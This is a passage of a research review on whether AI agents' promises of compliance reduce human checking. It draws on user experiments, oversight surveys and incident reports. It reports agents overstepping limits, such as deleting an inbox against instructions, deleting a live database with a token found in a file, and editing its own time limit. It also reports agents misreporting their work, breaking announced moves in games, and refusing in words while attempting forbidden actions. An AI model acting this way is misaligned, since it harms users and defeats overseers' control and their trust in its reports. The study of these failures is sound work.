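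Checking thus depended mainly on the person. Participants were somewhat more likely to consult ordinary websites when they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but they judged this difficulty poorly. Visiting more of these sites also did not make them more accurate. The experiment probably encouraged checking, since every page had a "Web Search" button and participants knew the extension was recording them. Many people also dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension.

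An assurance cannot reduce checking by people who never check, and it may not affect people who always do. Only 54 people in this sample (27 per cent) fell between these extremes. An assurance could therefore have a large effect on people who are open to persuasion but still have a small average effect.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult ordinary websites (p < 0.001), but Pyae found almost no correlation between general trust and how often people said they double-checked. Yazan and colleagues recorded website visits, which are better evidence than recollection, but they asked about trust after the task. People who looked nothing up would not have discovered the chatbot's errors, so trust may have reduced checking, but a lack of checking may also have preserved trust.

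### Failures and warnings that prompt a closer look

Before the coding experiment, Dissanayake's team interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that a reference to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested how long such an effect lasts. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had produced one piece of correct code in between. The first result comes from 12 people and the second from only six. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.046), and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

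They propose that a failure makes people alert and that a single success may be enough to relax them again. This does not quite fit their other figures. Participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the obvious failure in the same round. If alertness simply wore off, the rate after an intervening success should have returned to roughly that level, but it dropped to 9 per cent (1 in 11). The gap between 50 and 39 per cent could easily be due to chance, so the case for a short-lived effect depends heavily on the 1 in 11.

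A success after a failure may make people less careful than they were at the start, because the problem now seems to be over. Another possibility is that those six people were weaker programmers. Adjusting for task difficulty did not remove the difference, but it could not correct for programming skill. The 39 per cent is also an imperfect baseline, because half of those tasks were in the second round, when every participant had already seen the agent fail.

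A warning might prompt the same attention without a failure. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate or planning a trip. An outsider had secretly manipulated the agents they worked with into misleading them. One group saw a disclaimer once, at the beginning. Another saw a short reminder beside every response. A third group was interrupted by an alert when the agent's output was suspicious, and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

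When participants were asked afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual, 8.6 per cent of the disclaimer group answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0 per cent of the reminder group and 25.0 per cent of the alert group. In the disclaimer group, 2.7 per cent could also correctly explain what had gone wrong, compared with 17.2 per cent in the alert group. Every group received a warning, so the experiment cannot show whether the disclaimer had any effect. Only 24 per cent of the people shown the disclaimer said they had noticed it.

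A disclaimer that always appears, like an assurance that an agent gives every time, cannot show people which tasks are risky. The alert was more informative because it appeared when something was suspicious, showing people where to look. Even with the alert, three quarters of people reported nothing unusual.

The alert helped most where people could easily verify the output. The share who noticed something rose from 9.8 per cent with the disclaimer to 50 per cent with the alert in a web search task, and from 6.3 to 40 per cent in a cover letter task. It rose less for a travel itinerary (7.9 to 15 per cent) and for managing email (9.3 to 15 per cent). This pattern fits the checking rule if long itineraries take a lot of effort to check. The numbers are uncertain, though, because Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people in their methods but groups of 183, 60 and 60 in their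 results. If the smaller figures are right, each percentage for the alert comes from about 20 people.

Participants rated a medical task as the most dangerous, at 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed something unusual in only 7.3 per cent of cases. About three quarters of participants had said beforehand that they often double-check AI output, but they noticed problems about as often as the rest (8.3 per cent compared with 8.2 per cent). The experiment did not measure checking directly, so some participants may have looked carefully and found nothing.

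The warnings also reassured people. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the manipulation often said they trusted AI agents more afterwards. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". People may reason that a system which warns them about risks must be watching for risks on their behalf. Similarly, if an agent says "I can make mistakes, so please check my work", people could assume it is careful and check it less. Li and colleagues recorded only the rise in trust, so whether people also check less has yet to be tested.

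### A friendly tone and a justified refusal

In the experiment on factual questions, half of the participants had a neutral chatbot and half had a warm one that gave the same facts but used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" The warm tone made no detectable difference to whether people consulted other websites, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth nudges people to trust the chatbot when sources conflict. However, the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large (p = 0.057), so warmth may have made people slightly more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong.

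Either way, the result suggests that an assurance can affect how users interpret what they find, which a count of checks would miss. Suppose the user opens the list of changes and finds a new value in one contract's date field, which could be a harmless side effect or an edit. If the agent has said "I won't change anything", she may assume it is a side effect, even if she checked as much as she would have without the assurance.

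Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, studied an agent that openly refuses an instruction. Fifty-five volunteers from two US naval warfare centres read about two warehouse robots. A worker told each robot to put a pallet in a spot that happened to be in front of an emergency exit. One replied "Okay" and blocked the exit, while the other declined and explained that doing so would break safety regulations.

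The volunteers rated the robot that refused as more trustworthy than the obedient one, at 3.75 against 2.84 on a scale from 0 to 5. They were also more willing to rely on it, at 4.38 against 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they wanted "a good way to monitor" both robots' decisions about equally, with an average difference of 0.02 points. This is a rare direct sign that trust can rise a good deal without reducing the wish to monitor. Briggs and Wasylyshyn also report that people found the refusing robot less predictable, though the difference was small compared with the variation in individual answers.

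The robots were hypothetical, the volunteers had nothing to monitor, and the refusal was plainly justified. A robot that refused without good reason might have fared much worse. The finding still bears on agents that withhold an assurance when they would like to make an edit. For example, an agent that finds a misspelt company name could say that it wants to correct the spelling and ask for permission. The volunteers preferred a robot that spoke up, at least when it had a good reason, which may reassure developers who worry that users will dislike an agent that does not simply say "Okay".

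### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that varies what an agent says about its own compliance and then measures how much people check. Among the nearest studies, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a survey, in which software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on risk, trust, time and fatigue. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who did web tasks themselves with people who oversaw an agent. Experiments on how AI systems word their uncertainty mostly concern whether an answer is correct, not whether the system will follow its instructions.

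The contract review could serve as the task for such an experiment. Each participant would ask an agent to list the renewal clauses in ten folders, one after another, and to edit nothing. The experimenters would assign participants at random to one of four groups:

- The agent makes no statement about compliance and says only "I'll start now."
- The agent promises, "I won't change anything."
- The agent forecasts, "There is about a 1 in 10 chance that I will alter a contract."
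- The software gives the agent read-only access and shows this to the participant.

In the tenth folder, the agent would alter one contract, except in the group with read-only access, where it could not. This alteration would make the forecast true for the group that hears it. After each folder, participants could open a list of changes with one click, and the software would record whether they did. The main comparison would be how many people in each group opened the list for the tenth folder. By then they would have had time to form habits, but no violation would have made them wary yet. The group that hears no statement would show how much checking declines through routine alone.

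The experimenters could also set the payments so that the right choice under the checking rule is clear. Suppose a participant loses £1 for missing an alteration, and reading the list takes time worth 5p and reveals every change. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a violation is above 5 per cent. The true rate is 10 per cent, and the agent's promise, which it makes before every folder, does not lower it. People who hear the promise are therefore making a mistake if they open the list less often than people who hear no statement, whereas checking less because the software has blocked all edits is not a mistake.

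This would take far more participants than most of the experiments described so far. Suppose 60 per cent of people open the list when the agent makes no statement, and a promise lowers this to 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the experimenters would need the following number of people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 385

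Four groups of 385 make 1,540 people in total. If the experimenters compare each of the other three groups with the one that hears no statement, and correct for the three comparisons, they need about 513 people per group. Detecting a fall from 60 to 55 per cent would require about 1,530 per group, even without that correction. The plan-then-execute experiment had about 62 people in each of its four conditions, enough to reliably detect only a fall of about 24 percentage points or more.

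With 385 people per group, finding no difference would also be useful, because it would rule out a change of more than about 7 points in either direction. Ruling out an increase matters too, because a promise not to edit anything could make people check more by reminding them that the agent can edit.

Dissanayake's programmers nearly always checked something but still missed most of the silent defects, so the software should log clicks, how long people look at the altered contract, and whether they report it. Some of the alterations should be ambiguous, such as a changed date field, to test whether a promise makes people more forgiving of what they find. The experimenters could easily add an eleventh folder. After the violation, the agent could tell half of the participants "it won't happen again" and say nothing to the others, and the next click would show whether the renewed promise made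 people stop looking.

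## How people oversee deployed agents, and cases where an assurance or rule failed

Surveys, interviews and usage logs show how, and how much, people monitor agents in their own work, where a missed violation can have consequences for them. This gives a baseline for how much monitoring an assurance could reduce. Occasionally, these sources also show how users judge an agent's assurances.

### How closely practitioners say they watch

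For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 more. The 107 who answered the oversight questions could choose several answers.

| What respondents do | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result once it has finished | 52.3% |
| Set limits before it starts | 50.5% |
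| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review its changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files it reads | 26.2% |

The shares add up to far more than 100 per cent, so many people combine these approaches. Letting an agent run unwatched is sometimes reasonable. One interviewee did so while the agent wrote small tests inside a single folder, which might well be the right choice under the checking rule. Another described his method as "just hope it does the right thing." The survey does not separate these two kinds of user.

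About a third of respondents (31.8 per cent) said they watch an agent less after it has performed reliably several times, and a similar share said they have become less careful about its requests for permission. When asked about the agent's reasoning, 42.1 per cent said they sometimes cut short or skip their review because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. An interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said he would read nothing and test the work at the end. None of these people gave a promise by the agent as the reason, which fits the cockpit experiments, where monitoring fell without any assurance.

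In the survey, 62.6 per cent of practitioners said they sometimes doubted that an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee steps in when an agent says it has done something but doesn't show the changes. Another said that he trusted his tool, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to." An assurance might have little effect on people like these. However, the researchers recruited through professional contacts and online forums, and people with strong views about agents may have been more likely to respond.

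More experienced users also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. These developers configured the agent in advance, worked out a plan with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, but the code with silent defects in the coding experiment had also passed its tests.

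*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also describes developers in the same interviews who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Of the field evidence, this comes closest to showing an assurance taking the place of monitoring, because the developers relied on the agent's advance description of its work. A developer who does this may never compare the plan with the log of what the agent did.

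### What users do in recorded sessions

Logs of real sessions don't rely on users' memory or descriptions of themselves. In *SWE-chat* (2026), Baumann and colleagues collected such logs from coding agents and found that users interrupted the agent in about 5% of interactions but pushed back in roughly 40% of turns. People therefore seem to let the agent finish and object afterwards. Objecting afterwards works well for code, which a developer can restore from an earlier version, but it would not help the user with the forty contracts if the agent had already emailed one to a competitor.

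The most common users in these sessions were what the researchers call expert nitpickers, who keep a stable goal and meticulously correct the agent's output. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports from the same research that only 44 per cent of agent-written code survived into the final version. These figures reflect the problems people noticed and the code they threw away. A violation that nobody noticed would leave no objection in the log, and its code would count among the 44 per cent.

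Developers also handed agents some of the work of understanding and validating the agents' own code, according to Tang and colleagues' separate analysis of 11,579 sessions, which *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* summarises. A log of such a session would show plenty of checking, but much of it would be the agent's statements about itself.

Anthropic studied how users' oversight of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience (reprinted in the Greek Courier as *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They had apparently moved from approving each action to stepping in when something looked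 wrong.

These users would seem to have grown complacent if a researcher counted only their approvals, and more vigilant if the researcher counted only their interruptions. Neither count shows whether they caught more violations. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a sign of growing trust, but notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may just have been adjusting it to their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

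### Approval as a reflex

By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many people click through without reading, but the rate alone can't establish that. If only one request in 200 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 per cent.

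Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with an obviously dangerous command. The command was visible on the screen, so the testers did not have to rely on the agent's word. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

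These testers had less reason to be careful than most users. The code was not theirs and they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, so their *L* in the checking rule was close to zero. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful, however. The result is probably a poor estimate of how many dangerous commands developers approve in their own projects. The decline during a session is harder to attribute to low stakes, because the stakes were just as low at the beginning.

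If the user with the forty contracts caught violations at the testers' rate, reviewing the agent's requests for approval would save her 0.08 × 0.136 × 500, or about £5.44 per review. Each review would cost her £10 in time, so it would not be worth doing. An agent that asks permission for everything can therefore give its user a lot of work and little protection.

Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests to perform single actions. They may have rejected many plans because they wanted something better, not because they saw a danger. Still, a plan covers the whole task before work begins, so users can compare it with what they asked for. They can infer little about the agent's overall direction from a request to run one command.

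Anthropic's remedy was to give most of these decisions to a second automated system, which reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Inside the company, it also stopped an agent that had been asked to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic sells the product. Its comparison of real sessions is also weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and the analysis covered only sessions that a safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval.

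Letting users write their own rules in advance does not necessarily work better. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Participants' own rules blocked less overreach than asking them to approve each action or letting an automated reviewer decide. When they could set a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which left the decision for later, when they were busy. A human explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

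Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because overseeing agents wears down the skills that oversight needs. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their work is a position paper, and much of its evidence about lost skills comes from other uses of AI. They also warn of a feedback loop through training. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a "yes" from a user who didn't read the request could count as a sign that the agent did the right thing.

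### Checking as a habit

Pyae, in contrast to this picture of fading attention, concludes that people check routinely, whether or not they trust the system. The survey found a near-zero correlation between trust and checking, but among chatbot users. Another of its questions is more relevant to agents. About two thirds of the 153 respondents preferred to approve a chatbot's actions before it did anything automatically. Those who trusted the chatbot more were, if anything, slightly keener on this (a correlation of 0.19, though a rank-based version was smaller and not significant).

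Most of Pyae's respondents wanted an approval step, but Anthropic's testers, who had one, missed most of the dangerous commands. People who want to approve actions don't necessarily read them, and an approval step may even make people feel in control without getting them to look.

Pyae's findings are also compatible with the practitioners' reports of watching less after several reliable runs. Pyae compared different people at one moment, while the practitioners described changes in their own behaviour. For example, two users might have equal trust, but one checks nine answers in ten out of habit and the other checks three. Trust would not explain that difference, yet both might check less after a month without errors.

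Checking was uneven in Biswas and Lin's records of real conversations. When users replied to a checkable claim or recommendation, they asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7 per cent of the time. In the tenth of longer conversations with the most questioning, they did so at least 70 per cent of the time. A user who had just questioned one answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next, but this was mostly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Within a conversation, the link between one reply and the next was weak, and its direction varied with the method. Some people, or people discussing some topics, thus seem to question answers from start to finish, much as most participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues looked up either everything or nothing.

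The chatbot's wording made less difference. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10 per cent higher after answers that expressed uncertainty than after other answers (22 checks for every 100 acceptances instead of 20, for example), and 23 per cent higher after answers that suggested verifying them. These are associations, and a chatbot may hedge most on hard questions, when users also have most reason to check. If the associations carry over to agents at all, they suggest that a forecast such as "I may alter a contract" would prompt only a little more checking.

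### An inbox that the agent would not stop deleting

OpenAI told users of its ChatGPT agent that "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before consequential actions and they could interrupt it at any time. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, quote this assurance, which comes from the company rather than the agent, as typical of how companies describe human oversight. They argue that users can intervene only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and have the means to control it.

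In February 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw began deleting emails in bulk from the real inbox of Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta. According to her posts on X, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she saw the deletions on her phone, she told the agent to stop, but it carried on until she ran to the computer it was working from and stopped it there.

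Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule. It said that it did, that it had violated the rule, and that it had now written the rule into its memory file. Yue's explanation was that the size of the inbox had forced the software to compress the conversation, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The agent's answer is consistent with this, because her question had put the rule back in the model's context. The answer therefore can't show that the rule was available to the agent while it was deleting her email.

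Yue's posts contain an instruction and a confession, but no promise by the agent beforehand. She wrote that its record on the test inbox made her confident. She could not have learned of the risk from that record, however long it was, because the small inbox never triggered the compression. The entry in the memory file is slightly better than "it won't happen again" because she can open the file and see whether the rule is there, but it doesn't prevent the agent from deleting anything.

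### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that his coding agent had deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credentials problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The hosting company, Railway, kept the backups in the same place.

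The agent had standing instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane does not report that the agent had promised to follow them. Nobody was checking at that moment, and a person watching the screen would have had almost no time to react. The loss became apparent when rental companies could not find their customers' recent bookings. Railway later recovered the data.

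When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This confession is weak evidence about what caused the deletion, though readers found it striking. Passi and Singh call an agent's account of why it acted a poor substitute for a reliable record, because it can be incomplete or wrong. The hosting company's records can confirm that the agent sent the command, but not that it was guessing.

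In both cases, restricting the agent's access would have been a better safeguard than relying on what it said. Yue could have given the agent permission to read her email but not to delete it. Crane's token was meant for managing web addresses, and a version limited to that purpose could not have deleted a database. Practitioners seem to understand this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 98.1 per cent of respondents said they were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds, and one wanted to confine agents to selected folders to avoid having to pay constant attention. Such limits are a good reason to monitor less, provided the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh recall that in 2024 an automated research system built by Sakana AI ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code that set the limit.

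### Violations that are hard to recognise

One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* was less sure than Yue and Crane that something had gone wrong. He was debugging a program with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode where it was supposed to ask for permission, and he refused several of its requests. After a while it stopped asking but kept working. He concluded that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do."

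The agent may have done nothing wrong. When one route is blocked, an agent will often look for another, which may be harmless. A user who clicks "deny" when an agent asks to open a password file could mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that requires my password". The interviewee could not tell whether the agent had respected the limit he had in mind. An assurance such as "I'll stay within what you've allowed" would have been just as ambiguous, and he would have had no better way to test it.

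Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The software permitted all of these edits. An agent can therefore truthfully report that it stayed within its permissions after doing something the user never asked for.

Sometimes an agent's result looks right even though it didn't do the task as instructed. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory testing how well agents performed ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. The agent's figures fell within the range the scientists had set for a correct answer. When the team examined its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the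 average speed.

Checking the output would not have caught this, but reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from east to west. For another task, the lead researcher in the laboratory instead plotted the movements of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate when it walks, and could see at a glance if the analysis no longer matched the data. The plot would not reveal an error of a single video frame, however.

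### What a list of incidents leaves out

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a larger collection from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. Of these, 25 combined overreach with some form of deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

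That conclusion is only partly reassuring. An agent that had erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear on the list, and METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld worse cases. "Routine monitoring" also helps only if people do it, and two in five respondents to the practitioners' survey sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring.

METR took 18 of the catalogue's cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from documents that Anthropic published about its models, 3 from an OpenAI blog post, and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. The cases are therefore not a sample of what happens to ordinary users, and a developer that reports its incidents in detail will look worse than one that publishes nothing.

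Even with a complete list of violations, we couldn't tell whether to believe an agent's assurances. We could count how often an agent gave an assurance before a violation, but we would also need to know how often it gives the same assurance before it complies (*h* in Bayes' rule). That information is missing because nobody writes a post about an agent that said it would leave the contracts alone and kept its word.

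Estimating *h* requires records of ordinary sessions, good and bad, such as the 20,574 that *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* analyses. Neither logs nor incidents can show what a user would have done if the agent had said something else, however. If OpenClaw had promised Yue that it would wait for her approval, readers would probably have blamed the promise for her confidence. But she had already watched the agent behave well for weeks, and might have given it access to her real inbox without any promise.

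## How often agents do what they said they would do

To judge an agent's assurance, a user needs to know roughly how often agents break limits they have accepted. Researchers have counted complaints in coding sessions, had agents announce a move in a game before choosing one, and compared what agents wrote with what their tools did. Reported rates range from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, in large part because the studies count different things and give agents very different reasons to break their word.

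### Complaints in coding sessions

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Ningzhi Tang and colleagues had a language model read the logs of 20,574 coding sessions and pick out episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. In a second pass, the model discarded almost half of these, mostly because the log did not make clear whether the agent was at fault, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts read 200 of them and judged 93 per cent genuine.

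The most common complaint, in 38.33 per cent of the episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit constraint. One agent, asked for a minimal change to a single database column, expanded it into a full migration procedure. In 22.58 per cent, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by declaring success too early. Another agent confirmed that all ten parts of a task were complete, but the developer's next message reported an error caused by a missing database column. Both problems occurred in about 1,000 episodes, in which the agent claimed to have met a condition although the log showed that it had not. These episodes come closest to an agent falsely saying that it changed nothing.

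The percentages are shares of episodes, so 38 per cent is neither the share of sessions in which agents broke a constraint nor the share of developers' constraints that they broke. Nobody counted the constraints that agents kept, so the logs provide no rate of adherence. The percentages also leave out every violation that the developer missed, or noticed and repaired without comment. Tang and colleagues expect developers to complain about a broken rule more readily than about a small bug, which they can fix themselves, so the share of constraint violations may be too high. Violations that are hard to see, such as one altered date in forty contracts, would bias the share downwards.

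Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer relative to the number of messages developers sent, while constraint violations and misreports each made up a growing share of episodes. Violations can become rarer per message even as their share of episodes grows. For example, if episodes fell from 20 to 10 per hundred messages, and the share with a constraint violation rose from 30 to 45 per cent, violations would fall from 6 to 4.5 per hundred messages.

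Command-line agents, which developers tend to give larger jobs, also became more common in the data. They broke constraints in 49.49 per cent of their episodes, compared with 32.26 per cent for agents built into a code editor. The share of constraint violations rose significantly among both kinds of agent. The rise in misreports was not significant in either group alone, so the shift towards command-line agents may explain part of it. The researchers suggest that training may reward passing tests more than following instructions or reporting honestly, because tests are easier to score.

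In most episodes, developers lost only time and trust. Eleven did damage that was hard to undo, and in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. Episodes also tended to recur within a project. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same project had one 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent after a session without any. This may be because some projects are harder than others, but either way, a user who has just caught a violation should check the next session more closely, whatever the agent has said about the violation since.

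### Announcing one move and making another

Coding logs seldom record what an agent said it would do before it acted. A team led by Jerick Shi has studied whether agents do what they say by using economic games in which each player announces a move and then privately chooses one. In one game, five diners agree to split a bill equally. The expensive dish costs $8 and gives a diner $10 worth of enjoyment, while the cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. But whatever the others order, a diner gains $3.80 by switching to the expensive dish, because the others pay four fifths of the extra cost. An agent that has announced the cheap dish therefore has a reason to order the expensive one.

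In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six such games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its real move. The models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of scenarios, ranging from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. When a model could gain by breaking its announcement without harming the group, it did so 72.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 38.4 per cent when its gain would harm the group.

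These announcements were promises only in a loose sense. The experimenters wrote them to cover every possible combination, and the prompt told the model to maximise its own outcome without asking it to keep its word. A model that ignored the announcement was arguably following its instructions. The 56.6 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will break an assurance it has given to a user.

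In a second experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote their own announcements. Each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then chose a move after seeing everyone's announcements. The table shows how often agents acted against their announcements when five copies of the same model played together for ten rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
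|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a restaurant bill | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Going to a bar that is pleasant only when under half full | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Fishing in a lake that collapses if the group takes too much | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteering to bear a cost that spares everyone a larger one | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Paying into a shared pool | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Working on a project that pays according to the lowest effort | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

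Agents broke an average of 48.6 per cent of their announcements across the 18 combinations. In 79 per cent of these breaches, the agent's private plan had already named the move it then made. The clearest exception was GPT-5.2 in the volunteering game, where only 4.5 per cent of its breaches were planned.

Whether agents kept their announcements depended at least as much on the game as on the model. Claude kept every announcement in the game where pay depended on the lowest effort any agent made. An agent in that game gains nothing by persuading the others to work harder than it does, so Claude had no reason to lie. Incentives do not explain everything, though, since Llama broke a quarter of its announcements in the same game.

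The rates also count mismatches that harmed nobody. At the restaurant, the Llama agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off than if they had done as they said. The Claude agents ordered the expensive dish throughout. They broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, because they had mostly stopped announcing the cheap dish. A similar change would help the user with the forty contracts, because an agent that no longer says "I won't change anything" before an edit gives her a reason to check.

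Believing the announcements could leave an agent with less money. When one Llama agent dined with four Claude agents and announced first, it tended to order the cheap dish when the others had said they would. It netted about $0.02 per round, while the Claude agents averaged $2.62.

"Planned" here means that the model wrote a private plan on request. The prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which hints that the two might differ. In the earlier experiment with assigned announcements, most of the models usually broke them without acknowledging it in their reasoning. The results are compatible, because that experiment never asked for a plan. A model's honesty in one setting is also weak evidence about its honesty in another. GPT-5.2 broke nearly all its announcements at the restaurant, but it was also the chatbot in Anwar and Georgalos's prisoner's dilemmas,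 where promises of mutual cooperation almost always held.

### Words and actions in the same run

Agents are much more consistent when they have nothing to gain by misstating a decision and act on it immediately. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and write a decision, such as "call" or "raise", just before issuing the command to act. The command contradicted the stated decision in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

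When Wang instead used a simple program to guess the decision from the models' free-form reasoning, the apparent mismatch was 26.4 per cent for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Gemini. The reasoning often mentioned several options before settling on one, and the program picked the wrong one. Some reported gaps between what agents say and what they do may therefore come from misreading what they said.

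A second poker test is a better parallel to an assurance. An agent that says "I won't change anything" has stated a rule, which it has to apply again each time it meets a misspelt name. In the test, Haiku had to estimate its chance of winning, restate a betting rule, and then decide. In one hand it put its chance at 42 per cent when it needed only 16.7 per cent, and the rule it had just written required a raise. It called instead, because the hand looked marginal. In one run of this test, Haiku misapplied its stated rule in 13.9 per cent of decisions, and an added instruction to apply the rule mechanically lowered this to 6.8 per cent.

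The gap between what agents say and what they do is larger when they face requests they should refuse. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for handling confidential records in fields such as medicine and finance. Most of the requests used tricks meant to get around the models' safety training. The researchers recorded whether the agent attempted a forbidden action and whether its final message refused the request.

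When the developer's standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 verbally refused in 266 runs but also attempted a forbidden action in 211 of them (79 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 7 per cent of the runs in which it verbally refused. When the instructions told agents to make sure each action was authorised, this rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude to 31 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2.

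The refusal in these runs came after the agent had finished using its tools, so it is closer to a false completion report than to a broken promise. Some of the refusals may have been accurate, because in a third of the runs the software blocked forbidden actions and notified the agent. The published rates include these runs, so an agent that tried to open a patient's file, was blocked, and then wrote "I cannot provide these records" would count as a mismatch, although that sentence was true. But a user who reads only that sentence will not learn that the agent tried to open the file.

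*When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes the same pattern in several other tests, where agents wrote refusals that fit the policy while proposing unsafe actions. Preventing the actions did not necessarily stop the agents from proposing them. Similarly, Cartagena and Teixeira detected no fall in forbidden attempts when the software blocked them, although the block did reduce leaks of personal data. An enforced limit can therefore protect the contracts without making the agent more obedient. A clean record under read-only access gives the user no reason to expect the same conduct once the agent can edit.

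### Exceeding instructions in one run in five

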